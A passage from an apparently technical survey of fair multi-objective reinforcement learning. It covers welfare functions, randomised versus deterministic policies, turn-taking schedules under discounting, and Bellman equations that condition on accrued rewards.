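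d(s) = μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ d(s′)π(a′ | s′)P(s | s′, a′).

The new policy's visits satisfy the same equations, which have only one solution. If there were two, μ would cancel from their difference, and the difference would equal γ times the result of applying one step of the process to it. A step can't increase the total absolute size of the difference, so with γ below 1 the difference must be zero. The new policy therefore visits each state and takes each action there as often as the original, so the new taxi policy is also worth (5, 5). The possible occupancy measures form a closed and bounded set, so a continuous welfare function has a maximum on it, and a stationary policy attains that maximum.

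The new policy reproduces the averages but not the individual episodes. In the two-trip shift, the fair coin replaces the policy that serves whoever missed the first trip, and has the same SER but a lower ESR.

This also affects an example that Roijers and colleagues use to argue for memory. They apply max-min welfare to the value vector of an agent that has collected either (5, 0) or (3, 3) and must choose between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). Their policy takes (0, 5) after the first history and (4, 4) after the second. If the histories are equally likely and there is no discounting, the episode totals are (5, 5) and (7, 7), which average (6, 6). Choosing each action with equal probability, regardless of history, also averages (6, 6). Remembering the rewards therefore doesn't improve SER in this example, though it raises ESR from at most 5.5 to 6.

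#### Deadlines, discount factors and long-run averages

As in ordinary problems, a deadline can require a policy that depends on the time left, and randomising can't replace that dependence. Suppose a taxi at its depot has two steps left. A short trip gives rewards of (1, 1) to two people and returns to the depot, and a long trip gives (3, 3) and ends the shift. Taking the short trip and then the long one gives a total of (4, 4). A stationary policy that takes the long trip with probability p gives each person 3p + (1 − p)(2 + 2p) on average, which is never more than 3.125.

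Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, handle deadlines by giving each step its own occupancy measure, the probability of being in each state and taking each action at that step. This produces separate action probabilities for each step, so the optimal policy depends on the state and the step number, but still not on past rewards.

The proof also requires everyone to have the same discount factor, since otherwise each person has a different occupancy measure. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* studies sums of rewards with different discount factors. It shows that in some of these problems every stationary policy, even a randomised one, falls short of the optimum by more than some fixed amount, while deterministic policies that change over time can come arbitrarily close to it.

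Long-run averages without discounting are another exception, as the bridge example shows. If the taxi crosses with any positive probability at each step, it eventually crosses and never returns, so North's long-run average is 0. If it never crosses, South's is 0. Every stationary policy therefore has a max-min score of 0, while flipping a coin once at the start to decide whether to cross, and remembering the result, scores 1/2. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) proves that such problems can require both randomisation and memory, even to get close to the best averages.

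Siddique and colleagues also state their lemma for long-run averages, under an assumption about reachability between states that rules out one-way bridges. But even if the taxi can cross in both directions, earning nothing while it crosses, a stationary policy only approaches 1/2 each, because it must keep crossing to serve both sides and loses a reward each time. Tossing the coin at the start reaches exactly 1/2 each, so the lemma is reliable only for discounted returns.

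### Computing the policy

When the transition probabilities and rewards are known, the occupancy measure makes the search for a fair policy a standard optimisation problem. The action probabilities of a policy affect its returns in a complicated way, but returns are linear in x, and so are the balance equations. For max-min welfare, the problem is a linear program:

maximise z

subject to z ≤ Σₛ,ₐ Rᵢ(s, a)x(s, a) for every person i,

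Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′)x(s′, a′) for every state s,

and x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

The variable z is the return of the worst-off person. The formula for π(a | s) above converts the solution into action probabilities. In states that the policy never visits, the formula would divide by zero, and we can choose any action.

Perny and Weng (2010), in *On Finding Compromise Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, solved a closely related linear program. It minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, the vector of the best returns achievable for each objective alone. They tested it on a robot with two objectives moving around a grid. In one set of experiments, they added a reward of 5 to a randomly chosen objective for each action in the starting state, so that all deterministic policies had unbalanced returns. Their linear program's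 solutions were always well balanced, which required randomising.

The Gini function needs more constraints. Since it is the smallest of the weighted sums over all orderings of the people, one option is to require z to be at most each of these sums. Ten people have 3,628,800 orderings, though. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-objective Bandits*, use a much smaller program. They state it for costs, but the version for rewards is similar. Let L_d be the sum of the d lowest returns. Then

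W(v) = Σ_d (w_d − w_(d+1))L_d, with w_(n+1) = 0.

For (6, 3) and weights of 2/3 and 1/3, L₁ = 3 and L₂ = 9, and both are multiplied by 1/3, which gives the familiar score of 4. Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013), in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, use these partial sums to compare policies without choosing particular Gini weights. Each sum is itself the solution of a small maximisation:

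L_d = maxᵣ [d × r − Σⱼ max(r − vⱼ, 0)].

The full program therefore maximises Σ_d (w_d − w_(d+1))(d × r_d − Σⱼ b_jd), subject to b_jd ≥ r_d − Vⱼ, b_jd ≥ 0 and the same constraints on x as before. For ten people, this replaces the millions of orderings with 200 inequalities.

Nash welfare isn't linear, but its maximiser also maximises Σᵢ log Vᵢ, provided that some policy gives everyone a positive return. This sum is concave in x and the constraints are linear, so the problem is a convex program and any local maximum is global. Taking logarithms can change the ranking of policies under ESR, but not here, because SER applies the welfare function after averaging.

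Designers who want to combine two policies have to average their occupancy measures, not their action probabilities. Never crossing the bridge is worth (10, 0), and always crossing it is worth (0, 10). Averaging their action probabilities gives a taxi that crosses with probability 1/2 at each step, which is worth about (0.91, 9.09) because the taxi rarely stays in the north for long. As we saw, the taxi has to cross with probability 1/11 to get the average value, (5, 5).

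#### How much randomising an optimum needs

With n people, the designer never needs to mix more than n deterministic policies, however many states there are. Some optimal value vector always lies on a flat face of the achievable set's boundary, and that face has at most n − 1 dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point on such a face is a weighted average of at most n of its corners. Two policies are therefore enough for two people, but their value vectors have to be neighbouring corners of the set, as Roijers and colleagues note. In the version of White's problem with (2, 2), mixing the two lopsided actions is worse than choosing the action at the corner between them.

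A single stationary policy doesn't need to randomise much either. If we fix the returns of everyone but the last person at their values in an optimal value vector and maximise the last person's return, we get a linear program. With |S| states and n people, it has |S| + n − 1 equations, so some optimal solution has at most that many positive variables. Each state the policy visits needs at least one of them, which leaves at most n − 1 additional actions across all states. For two people, the policy therefore needs to randomise between two actions in at most one state. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves similarly that, for average costs, one randomised state is enough for any point on an edge between two neighbouring corners of the Pareto front.

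#### Dependence on the starting point

In an ordinary problem, one policy can be optimal from every starting state. Under SER this no longer holds, so the programs include μ. Ogryczak, Perny and Weng (2013) found that their balanced policies depend on the initial state and violate the Bellman principle, and they used a linear program to get around this in *A Compromise Programming Approach to Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*.

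Cousins and colleagues give a simple example. Two actions give rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) at every step, but in some episodes the first person receives a reward of 1 before the choices begin. With γ = 0.9 and max-min welfare, the agent should choose the first action with probability 4/9 in those episodes, which gives the first person an expected discounted reward of 1 + 9 × 4/9 = 5 and the second 9 × 5/9 = 5. Without the head start, the probability should be 1/2. The agent faces the same state and the same future either way, so a method that uses only the current state and future rewards can't find both answers.

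### Learning the policy from experience

The programs above assume that the designer knows the environment. A learner has to estimate the rewards and transitions while acting, and is usually judged by its regret, the difference between the optimal score and its own.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues study the one-state case with the Gini function and unknown average costs. Their algorithm keeps a probability for each action, estimates the average cost vectors, and shifts the probabilities in the direction that most improves the estimated Gini score. After T rounds, the gap to the best mix is of order 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. They warn against computing the Gini score of each round's vector and passing it to an ordinary single-reward algorithm. In White's problem, every action has a Gini score of 1, so such an algorithm would receive the same score whichever action it chose.

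Mandal and Gan extend learning guarantees to many states, with episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm keeps a set of transition probabilities that are plausible given the data so far. In each episode, it follows the policy with the highest welfare under the most favourable of these probabilities. If the policy does badly, the data from the episode narrow the set. For max-min and Gini welfare, the total regret after T episodes is at most of order H²S√(AT), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, again omitting logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many episodes.

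For Nash welfare the bound is nH^(n+1)S√(AT), which grows exponentially with the number of people. Mandal and Gan also prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable. However, they define Nash welfare as the product of the returns, not the geometric mean, so it can be as large as Hⁿ, which is 100,000 with ten steps and five people. Relative to this maximum, the bound is nHS√(AT), which grows only linearly with the number of people.

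Mandal and Gan prefer Nash welfare because it is the only measure that meets their four axioms when every state has at least four actions. The axioms are efficiency, impartiality, continuity, and a requirement that the comparison between two policies depend only on the ratio of each person's returns under them. Max-min and Gini welfare violate the last one. Mandal and Gan also show that the Nash-optimal policy gives each of the n people at least 1/n of what they would get from the max-min-optimal policy, and that no better guarantee is possible.

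Each planning step takes polynomial time for max-min and Nash welfare. For the Gini function, Mandal and Gan use one constraint per ordering of the people, so the time grows faster than exponentially with the number of people. They leave a faster method as an open question, but the smaller Gini program that Busa-Fekete and colleagues use would probably avoid most of the extra computation.

Cousins and colleagues judge a learner by the policies it proposes, because a single action can't show whether a randomised policy is fair. At each step, their learner, E4, either takes an exploratory action or outputs a complete policy for the current state. It treats a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough. If it is likely to reach an unknown state soon, it heads there to explore. Otherwise it solves the convex program with its estimates and outputs the resulting policy. With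 high probability, every policy it outputs has welfare within ε of the optimum, and the number of exploratory actions is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/(1 − γ), and only logarithmic in the number of people. These guarantees hold even if an adversary changes the welfare function or moves the agent to a different state after each policy.

The guarantee covers max-min and Gini welfare but not Nash welfare, the geometric mean of people's returns. It requires a limit on how fast welfare can change as returns change, and Nash welfare has no such limit when a return is near zero. If one person has a return of 1 and the other's rises from 0 to 0.0001, Nash welfare rises from 0 to 0.01, a hundred times as much. A tiny error in estimating the worst-off person's return can therefore cause a much larger error in Nash welfare.

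## Carrying out a mixture: coin flips or taking turns

SER depends only on the average return, but policies with the same average can produce very different episodes. Suppose an agent has ten steps, without discounting, and gives one unit to either A or B at each step. It can average (5, 5) by flipping a coin at the start and giving everything to the winner, which is a mixture policy. It can also flip a coin at every step, or alternate between A and B. All three have an SER of 5 under max-min, Gini and Nash welfare, but their ESR scores differ.

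| Method | Possible returns | What the agent must remember | Max-min ESR | Gini ESR | Nash ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin per episode | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | The result of the coin | 0 | 3.33 | 0 |
| One coin per step | Any split of ten units | Nothing | 3.77 | 4.59 | 4.72 |
| Taking turns | Always (5, 5) | Whose turn it is | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The 3.77 comes from the binomial distribution. Ten coin flips have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences. A gets exactly one unit in 10 of them, two in 45, three in 120, four in 210 and five in 252, and the same numbers apply to B. The worse-off person therefore expects

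[2 × (1 × 10 + 2 × 45 + 3 × 120 + 4 × 210) + 5 × 252] / 1,024 = 3,860 / 1,024 ≈ 3.77.

Only about a quarter of the sequences split the units evenly. Over more steps the shares tend to get closer to equal, and with 100 steps the worse-off person gets about 46 units on average, compared with a fair share of 50. A single coin flip at the start leaves one person with nothing, however long the episode is.

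An agent with neither a clock nor memory can't take turns. It can only choose a probability of serving A that stays the same at every step. Always serving the same person scores 0, while a probability of 1/2 scores 3.77, the best such an agent can do. So a stochastic policy can beat every fixed action under ESR as well, because randomness substitutes for memory. With one bit of memory, the agent could do better by taking turns. The mixture policy also needs one bit, to store the result of its coin flip.

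Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, cite a classical result, Kuhn's theorem, which shows that any policy that randomises at every step is equivalent to drawing a deterministic policy at the start. For example, flipping a coin at each of the ten steps is the same as drawing one of the 1,024 possible schedules. If the process never ends, the draw has to be from uncountably many schedules. But a finite mixture is enough when only the average payoffs matter. Main and Randour prove that mixing at most n + 1 deterministic policies, possibly with memory, can reproduce any achievable vector of n expected payoffs, as long as every policy's expected payoffs are finite. This result is not limited to discounted returns.

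In one of their examples, a commuter wants a more than 90% chance of getting to work on time and an average travel time of less than 27 units. The train is fast but often delayed by a strike, and the bicycle is slow. No deterministic policy meets both goals, but the commuter can meet them by choosing at random, before setting out, between always waiting for the train and trying it twice before cycling.

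When actions change the state, taking turns may not reach the average exactly. For the taxi with the one-way bridge and γ = 0.9, flipping a coin once at the start gives a max-min ESR of 0, and crossing with probability 1/11 at every step gives 2.32. A taxi with a clock can stay in the north for seven steps and then cross, which gives North 5.22 and South 4.78 every time. Its SER is slightly below 5 because no whole number of steps splits the total evenly, but its ESR of 4.78 is more than twice that of choosing randomly at each step.

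Turns may also need to be long when switching takes time. If a taxi can cross in either direction but earns nothing while crossing, then in 101 steps it can give each side 50 units by crossing once, halfway through. If it crosses after every trip, the two sides get only 26 and 25 units.

### Turns under discounting

Discounting favours whoever goes first. In White's problem, alternating between the actions worth (3, 0) and (0, 3) gives the first person a per-step average of 3/(1 + γ) and the second person 3γ/(1 + γ). The second person gets more than 1 when γ exceeds 0.5, so alternation then beats always taking the (1, 1) action, as Roijers and colleagues note.

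With a lower discount factor, the agent can serve one person at the first step and the other at every later step. The first step has 1 − γ of the total weight, so their averages are 3(1 − γ) and 3γ. Both are above 1 when γ is between 1/3 and 2/3.

| γ | Strict alternation | One person once, then the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (2.14, 0.86) | (1.8, 1.2) |
| 0.5 | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| 0.6 | (1.88, 1.13) | (1.2, 1.8) |
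| 0.9 | (1.58, 1.42) | (0.3, 2.7) |

If γ is 1/3 or less, no deterministic schedule gives both people more than 1, because whoever misses out the first time the agent takes a lopsided action can't gain enough later to more than make up for it. The coin flip gives (1.5, 1.5) on average for any γ.

For any γ of at least 0.5, a deterministic schedule can also reach the even split exactly. At each step, the agent serves whoever has the lower discounted total so far, or A if the totals are equal. With γ = 0.9 and one unit per step, the schedule starts as follows.

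| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person served | A | B | B | A | B | A | A | B |
| Value of the unit | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.590 | 0.531 | 0.478 |
| A's total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.729 | 1.729 | 2.319 | 2.851 | 2.851 |
| B's total | 0 | 0.9 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 2.366 | 2.366 | 2.366 | 2.844 |

After 20 steps the totals differ by only 0.0002, and both approach 5. Strict alternation ends at 5.26 and 4.74.

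The schedule works because the gap between the totals never exceeds the value of all the remaining steps. Shallit (2026) proves this by induction in *The speed of convergence in the Cooper-Dutle dueling game*. Let D be the gap before a step worth w, let R be the value of that step and all later ones, and suppose D is at most R. Serving the person who is behind changes the gap to |D − w|. If D is at least w, the new gap is D − w, which is at most R − w, the value of the later steps. If D is less than w, the new gap is at most w, and the later steps are together worth γw/(1 − γ), which is at least w when γ is at least 0.5. The value of the remaining steps shrinks to zero, so the gap does too. When γ is below 0.5, the first step is worth more than all the others combined, so no sequence of turns can be exactly even.

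The rule comes from a puzzle about duels. *Greedy Galois Games* (Cooper and Dutle, 2011) describes two duelists with equally poor aim who always give the next shot to whoever is less likely to have won so far. If each shot hits with probability 1 − γ, the chance that the duel is still going is multiplied by γ after each shot, just as discounting multiplies a reward's value by γ at each step. Cooper and Dutle proved that as γ approaches 1, the order of shots approaches the Thue-Morse sequence. This sequence starts with A and grows by repeatedly appending a copy of itself with the letters swapped, which gives AB, then ABBA, then ABBABAAB. By Shallit's formula, the greedy schedule at γ = 0.9 matches this sequence for exactly the first 20 steps.

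When γ is very close to 1, the rule first evens out the number of turns, then their average timing, and then how spread out they are (Khovanova and Madhavarapu, 2026, *Fair Duels after a False Start*). ABAB gives both people two turns, but A's come earlier on average. ABBA evens out the average timing, but A's turns are more spread out, which gives A a slight advantage.

Khovanova and Madhavarapu also study what happens after a mistake. If A wrongly gets the first two turns, the rule gives B the next two, then repeats BA four times and BAAB twelve times, and eventually settles into a repeating block of 16 turns. Whether B can fully catch up depends on the discount factor. Shallit's induction works from any gap no larger than the total value of the remaining turns. At γ = 0.9, the gap after two turns for A is 1.9 and the remaining turns are worth 8.1, so the totals even out. At γ = 0.6, the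 gap is 1.6 and the remaining turns are worth only 0.9, so B never catches up.

Schedules can also reach uneven targets. *Refundable Deposits* (2026), a paper on repeated games, restates a result that Sorin proved in 1986. If the same choice recurs forever and the set of achievable averages has L corners, deterministic sequences can reach every point in the set exactly when γ is at least 1 − 1/L. White's triangle has three corners, so 2/3 is enough for every point in it. If ten people take turns receiving one unit, the bound is 0.9. Below that, an equal split is impossible because the first person served already gets more than a tenth of the total.

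An exactly even schedule can still look unfair partway through. At γ = 0.5, serving A once and B ever after splits the value equally, but A receives nothing after the first step. A designer may want the rest of the schedule to look fair at every point, especially if people can leave. Fudenberg and Maskin (1991) showed in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games* that, for γ close enough to 1, some deterministic sequence reaches the target and keeps the average of the remaining payoffs close to it at every step.

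### Objections to random decisions

Roijers and colleagues see no reason to rule out stochastic policies in most applications, but they make an exception for medicine, where it may be inappropriate to choose a patient's treatment by coin flip. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, add that random behaviour is hard to reproduce, which complicates debugging, and that a manufacturer wants all its products to have the same design. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

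Some of these problems are fairly easy to solve. The car would not drive erratically if it picked its route at random before setting off and then kept to it. Engineers can replay a random run if the system records its random numbers. The medical objection is harder to answer, because a patient who is treated only once may get the worse option whether the system flips the coin at the start or at every step. Alternating treatments between patients would be deterministic, but it would ignore the individual patient's interests just as much. So the objection is to using SER here, and banning randomness doesn't answer it.

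A mixture can also make results less consistent. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, consider a delivery task where the goal is to minimize average time while succeeding at least 88% of the time. The best deterministic policy succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 time units on average. Using a risky policy with probability 0.65 and a safe one otherwise does better on both counts, at 90.25% and 13.2 units. But the safe policy always succeeds and takes 22 units, while the risky one fails 15% of the time and takes 10 units when it succeeds. Vamplew and colleagues note that users may prefer a deterministic policy's more consistent results. If each delivery is for a different customer, the mixture also exposes some customers to a risk that others don't face.

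### What a ban on randomising costs

If an episode has only one choice, as in Diamond's example of the indivisible good, the agent cannot take turns within it, so a ban on randomizing leaves no substitute for the coin flip. The agent could alternate from one episode to the next, but it would need a counter that carries over between them. With three undiscounted steps, the best deterministic split is (2, 1), while a coin averages (1.5, 1.5). The loss in max-min SER is at most half a unit for any number of steps, so it matters little in long episodes.

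A policy with a clock can come very close to the best mixture even when turns don't divide evenly. Main and Randour describe a problem in which A's discount factor is 3/4 and B's is 1/2. A receives one unit at the start, and the agent can serve B for any number of steps before serving A forever. Serving B for five steps gives A 1.949 and B 1.9375. A mixture that sometimes serves B for six steps instead raises max-min SER only from 1.9375 to about 1.939. Randomising can't replace the clock here, because each possible switching time gives a different corner of the achievable set.

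Some deterministic policies rely on randomness in the environment instead of making random choices. In an example from Delgrange and colleagues, an agent should reach one goal with probability 1/2ᵏ and another goal otherwise. A single random choice would achieve this, but a deterministic policy can instead repeat an action that reaches the second goal half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. If the agent is still there after k attempts, it heads for the first goal. This takes k memory states, the fewest any deterministic policy can use. For k = 10, the agent needs ten memory states to replace one random choice with probability 1/1,024.

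A ban also makes the best policy harder to compute. Suppose a single request arrives in each episode, and it is one of five types, with probabilities 8/30, 7/30, 6/30, 5/30 and 4/30. The agent must always assign requests of the same type to the same person. To give A and B equal expected amounts, the designer has to divide the numbers 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 into two groups with the same total. One solution is 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4, but the obvious method of assigning the largest remaining number to whoever has less gives totals of 17 and 13. Five types have 32 possible assignments, and fifty have about 10¹⁵. If coin flips are allowed, the agent can flip for every request, and the designer doesn't have to search for an equal division.

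Delgrange and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that deciding whether a deterministic stationary policy can achieve a given pair of expected returns is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. If the agent may randomise, linear programming solves the problem for discounted returns. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) also uses linear programming for the probabilities of reaching several goals.

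Many practical cases are still manageable. Delgrange and colleagues encoded the choice of one action per state as an integer program and tested this method on 13 benchmarks. Their software approximated all the best trade-offs for a model with about 200,000 states in 400 seconds, but took 2,042 seconds for one with only 117 states and did not finish within the two-hour limit for some others. In one benchmark, deterministic policies that could switch once between two memory states achieved noticeably better trade-offs than stationary ones.

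A designer who accepts a small error can avoid some of this difficulty. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* studies agents that maximise one expected return while keeping others within set limits, such as a minimum return for each of the other people. Finding the best deterministic policy for this problem is also NP-hard, but the paper gives an algorithm that finds a near-optimal one in polynomial time.

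## Fair episodes: acting on the rewards already received

Under ESR, each episode has to be fair on its own, so an agent that has favoured someone early in an episode should make up for it before the episode ends. Fan and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that buys dessert for a household whose members like different desserts. What it should buy this week depends on who got their favourite last week, even if the shop and the prices haven't changed.

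They also show how much an agent can lose by ignoring the past. In one example, the environment first gives a reward of 1 to one of n people, chosen uniformly at random. It then moves to the same state regardless of who was chosen. There the agent chooses one person to leave out, and everyone else receives a reward of 1. If it leaves out the person who already has a reward, everyone ends with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. If it leaves out anyone else, that person ends with 0 and the person rewarded first ends with 2, so Nash welfare is 0.

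A stationary policy leaves out person i with some fixed probability pᵢ. Each person is the right one to leave out with probability 1/n, so

ESR = Σᵢ (1/n) × pᵢ = 1/n.

The probabilities pᵢ add up to 1, so the result is the same whether the agent always leaves out the same person or draws someone at random. Knowing the time step doesn't help either, because the choice always comes at the same step. An agent that remembers who got the first reward scores 1. With ten people, an agent that doesn't remember loses 90% of that welfare. An agent that can store only m different values can be right in at most m of the n cases, so it scores at most m/n.

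Max-min welfare gives the same numbers, but the Gini function penalizes a wrong choice less, lowering the score only by the difference between the largest and smallest weights. With ten people and weights of 10/55, 9/55 and so on down to 1/55, a wrong choice still scores 0.84, and a stationary policy averages 0.85. Under SER, an agent that draws the person at random loses nothing, because everyone expects 1/n from the first reward and 1 − 1/n from the second, which add up to 1. For ten people, the same policy has a perfect SER score and a Nash ESR score of 0.1.

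### Adding the accrued reward to the state

The ordinary Bellman equation compares future returns without counting the rewards already received. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives the example of a choice between future returns of (1, 1) and (10, 0) for two people. The Nash welfare of these returns is 1 and 0, so the first looks better. But if the two people have already received (0, 10), their totals would be (1, 11) or (10, 10), with Nash welfare of 3.32 and 10, so the second is better.

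The solution is to apply the welfare function only to the total reward at the end of the episode. Suppose an episode has T steps, t of them remain, and the accrued reward is c. Rewards are discounted from the start of the episode, so if the return from now on is g, the final total is c + γᵀ⁻ᵗg. The probability of each possible g depends only on the current state and the agent's later actions. The agent can therefore choose the best action using only the current state, the accrued reward and the time left, without remembering the rest of the history.

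Let V*(s, c, t) be the highest expected welfare that the agent can still achieve. When no steps remain, there is nothing left to decide:

V*(s, c, 0) = W(c).

With t steps left, the agent takes an action, adds its reward to c and moves to the next state:

V*(s, c, t) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′, c + γᵀ⁻ᵗR(s, a), t − 1).

Peng and colleagues prove this extended Bellman equation by induction on t. Unlike the ordinary equation, it has no separate term for the current reward, which matters only through its effect on c. The equation assumes that the state and action determine the reward. If the reward is random, as in the two-trip shift, the average must also include the possible rewards, because replacing them with their mean would lose the information about who received what.

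In the paper's smallest problem, a taxi starts in neighbourhood A and has three steps before it must recharge. At each step it can serve a ride where it is, worth (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, or drive to the other neighbourhood for no reward. Without discounting, the best returns it can reach are (3, 0) by staying in A, (0, 2) by going straight to B, and (1, 1) by serving one ride in each. Of these, only (1, 1) has positive Nash welfare.

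The table works backwards from the last step and covers every situation that the taxi can reach.

| Steps left | Position | Accrued reward | Value of serving | Value of driving | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 1 | B | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | Serve |
| 1 | B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 1 | A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 2 | A | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | Drive |
| 2 | B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Either |
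| 3 | A | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | Serve |

For example, when the taxi is in A with two steps left and an accrued reward of (1, 0), serving leads to the state in the first row, worth 0, and driving leads to the state in the second row, worth 1. The optimal policy is to serve A, drive to B and serve there.

In A, this policy serves at first and drives one step later, which no deterministic stationary policy can do. A stochastic stationary policy that serves in A with probability p reaches (1, 1) only if it serves once and then drives, so its Nash ESR is at most p(1 − p), and never more than 1/4. The SER optimum stays in A in 40% of episodes and goes straight to B in the rest. It averages (1.2, 1.2), which is better for both neighbourhoods than (1, 1), but in every episode one of them gets nothing.

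The best action depends on the time left as well as the accrued reward. Suppose the taxi is in A with an accrued reward of (3, 1). With two steps left, it should drive to B and serve there, because this gives (3, 2), with a Nash welfare of 2.45, while serving in A gives (5, 1), with a Nash welfare of 2.24. With one step left, it should serve in A, since driving would add no reward. Peng and colleagues argue that a policy that ignores the time left can lose almost all of the achievable welfare. However, their example uses the function x₁ + x₂², which isn't concave and can favour unequal returns.

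A discounted task without a deadline has no last step to work backwards from, but the designer can cut it off once the remaining rewards are negligible. For n people and rewards between 0 and 1, Peng and colleagues show that the cut changes the return vector by at most δ if

T ≥ (1/(1 − γ)) × ln(√n / (δ(1 − γ))).

For two people, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, this gives 50 steps.

### Why randomising adds nothing

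Once the state includes the accrued reward and the time left, maximising ESR is an ordinary single-reward problem. The agent receives nothing until the last step, and then receives W(c). The single-reward theorem applies, so some deterministic policy on the augmented state is optimal.

The same argument fails for SER because a mixture of two policies can score higher than either one. In White's problem, two policies that each have a max-min score of 0 combine to score 1.5. Under ESR, a mixture's score is the weighted average of its policies' scores, so an even mixture of policies scoring 2 and 4 scores 3. Randomness can help under ESR only as a substitute for missing information. It raises the memoryless taxi's score from 0 to 1/4, but the full augmented state raises it to 1.

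Some papers say that SER requires the accrued reward too. Mertens and colleagues add it to the state under both criteria. Siddique and colleagues, in their work on inference-time alignment, aim to maximise the Gini welfare of average returns and argue that the best action generally depends on past rewards. For SER, this is true only if the policy must be deterministic, since the occupancy measure shows that a stochastic policy doesn't need past rewards. Their argument therefore suits ESR better than their stated objective.

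### When the agent can do without memory

With a fixed weighted sum, the agent can ignore the rewards it has already received, because they add the same amount to the score whatever it does next.

An agent also needs no separate record if the environment's state already determines the accrued reward. Vamplew and Foale mention tasks in which all rewards arrive at the final step, so the accrued reward is zero whenever the agent chooses. In other tasks, the state contains only part of the record. In Peng and colleagues' second environment, an agent gathers resources on a grid while avoiding enemies. The state includes which resources the agent has collected, so it determines the reward for resources so far, but not the damage from enemies.

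Vamplew and Foale also list fully deterministic environments, but even there the state determines the accrued reward only if the agent never returns to that state. In the three-step taxi problem, which is deterministic, the taxi can be in A with an accrued reward of (0, 0) and, one step later, be in A with (1, 0). Reacting to accrued rewards is useful only when chance affects what people receive. In a deterministic environment, the designer can work out the best sequence of actions in advance, and the agent needs only a clock to follow it.

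Even then, the best action may be the same after every history. In the example from Roijers and colleagues, the agent has already received either (5, 0) or (3, 3) and must choose between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). We earlier applied max-min welfare to the average return, but under ESR we score each episode's total separately. In the last column, w is the Gini weight on the worse-off person.

| Accrued reward | Choice | Total | Max-min | Nash | Gini |
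|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (4, 4) | (9, 4) | 4 | 6 | 9 − 5w |
| (5, 0) | (0, 5) | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (3, 3) | (4, 4) | (7, 7) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| (3, 3) | (0, 5) | (3, 8) | 3 | 4.90 | 8 − 5w |

Under max-min welfare, the agent needs memory, because (0, 5) is better after (5, 0) and (4, 4) is better after (3, 3). Under Nash welfare, (4, 4) is better in both cases, so the agent doesn't need memory. Under the Gini function, (4, 4) is always better after (3, 3), and (0, 5) is better after (5, 0) only if 9 − 5w is less than 5, where w is the weight on the smaller total reward. The agent therefore needs memory only if w exceeds 0.8, and it can ignore the past with the usual weight of 2/3.

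After (5, 0), choosing (0, 5) instead of (4, 4) leaves the better-off person with 4 less and the other with 1 more. This raises Gini welfare if w is greater than 4(1 − w), which gives the threshold of w = 4/5. Max-min welfare rises whenever the worse-off person gains, however much the better-off person loses, provided that the better-off person doesn't become the worse-off one.

A designer can also calculate how much memory raises the ESR. With memory, the agent picks the best action for each accrued reward, and the ESR is the average of the resulting scores. Without memory, it has to pick one action for all accrued rewards, so the ESR is the highest average score that any single action achieves. If the two histories are equally likely, memory raises max-min ESR only from (4 + 7)/2 = 5.5 to (5 + 7)/2 = 6. This gain may be too small to justify using memory, especially since an agent that uses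 accrued rewards must keep receiving reward signals after deployment.

### Why the best policy is hard to compute

The extended Bellman equation gives an exact solution, but the table of values can be enormous. Suppose the agent gives one unit to A or B at each of 30 steps, with γ = 0.9. The environment has only one state, but every sequence of choices leads to a different accrued reward, so there are 2³⁰ (more than a billion) possible accrued rewards after the last step. Without discounting, there would be only 31 possible accrued rewards at that point.

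For Nash welfare, Fan and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this kind of difficulty in general. They start from the problem of dividing items that can't be split, such as paintings, among several people. Person i values item j at uᵢⱼ, and the value of a share is the sum of the values of its items. They turn this into a decision process with one state per item. In each state, the agent chooses who gets the item, that person receives a reward equal to its value to them, and the process moves to the next item. Each person's return is then the value of their share, so a policy with high Nash welfare gives a division with high Nash welfare.

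An efficient algorithm for finding good policies would therefore also be an efficient algorithm for dividing items. But the division problem is APX-hard, which means that, for some fixed factor greater than 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within that factor of the optimum unless P = NP. The same is then true of finding a policy. The problem is hard because the right owner for one item depends on who gets all the others. Uncertainty plays no part, since the process is deterministic.

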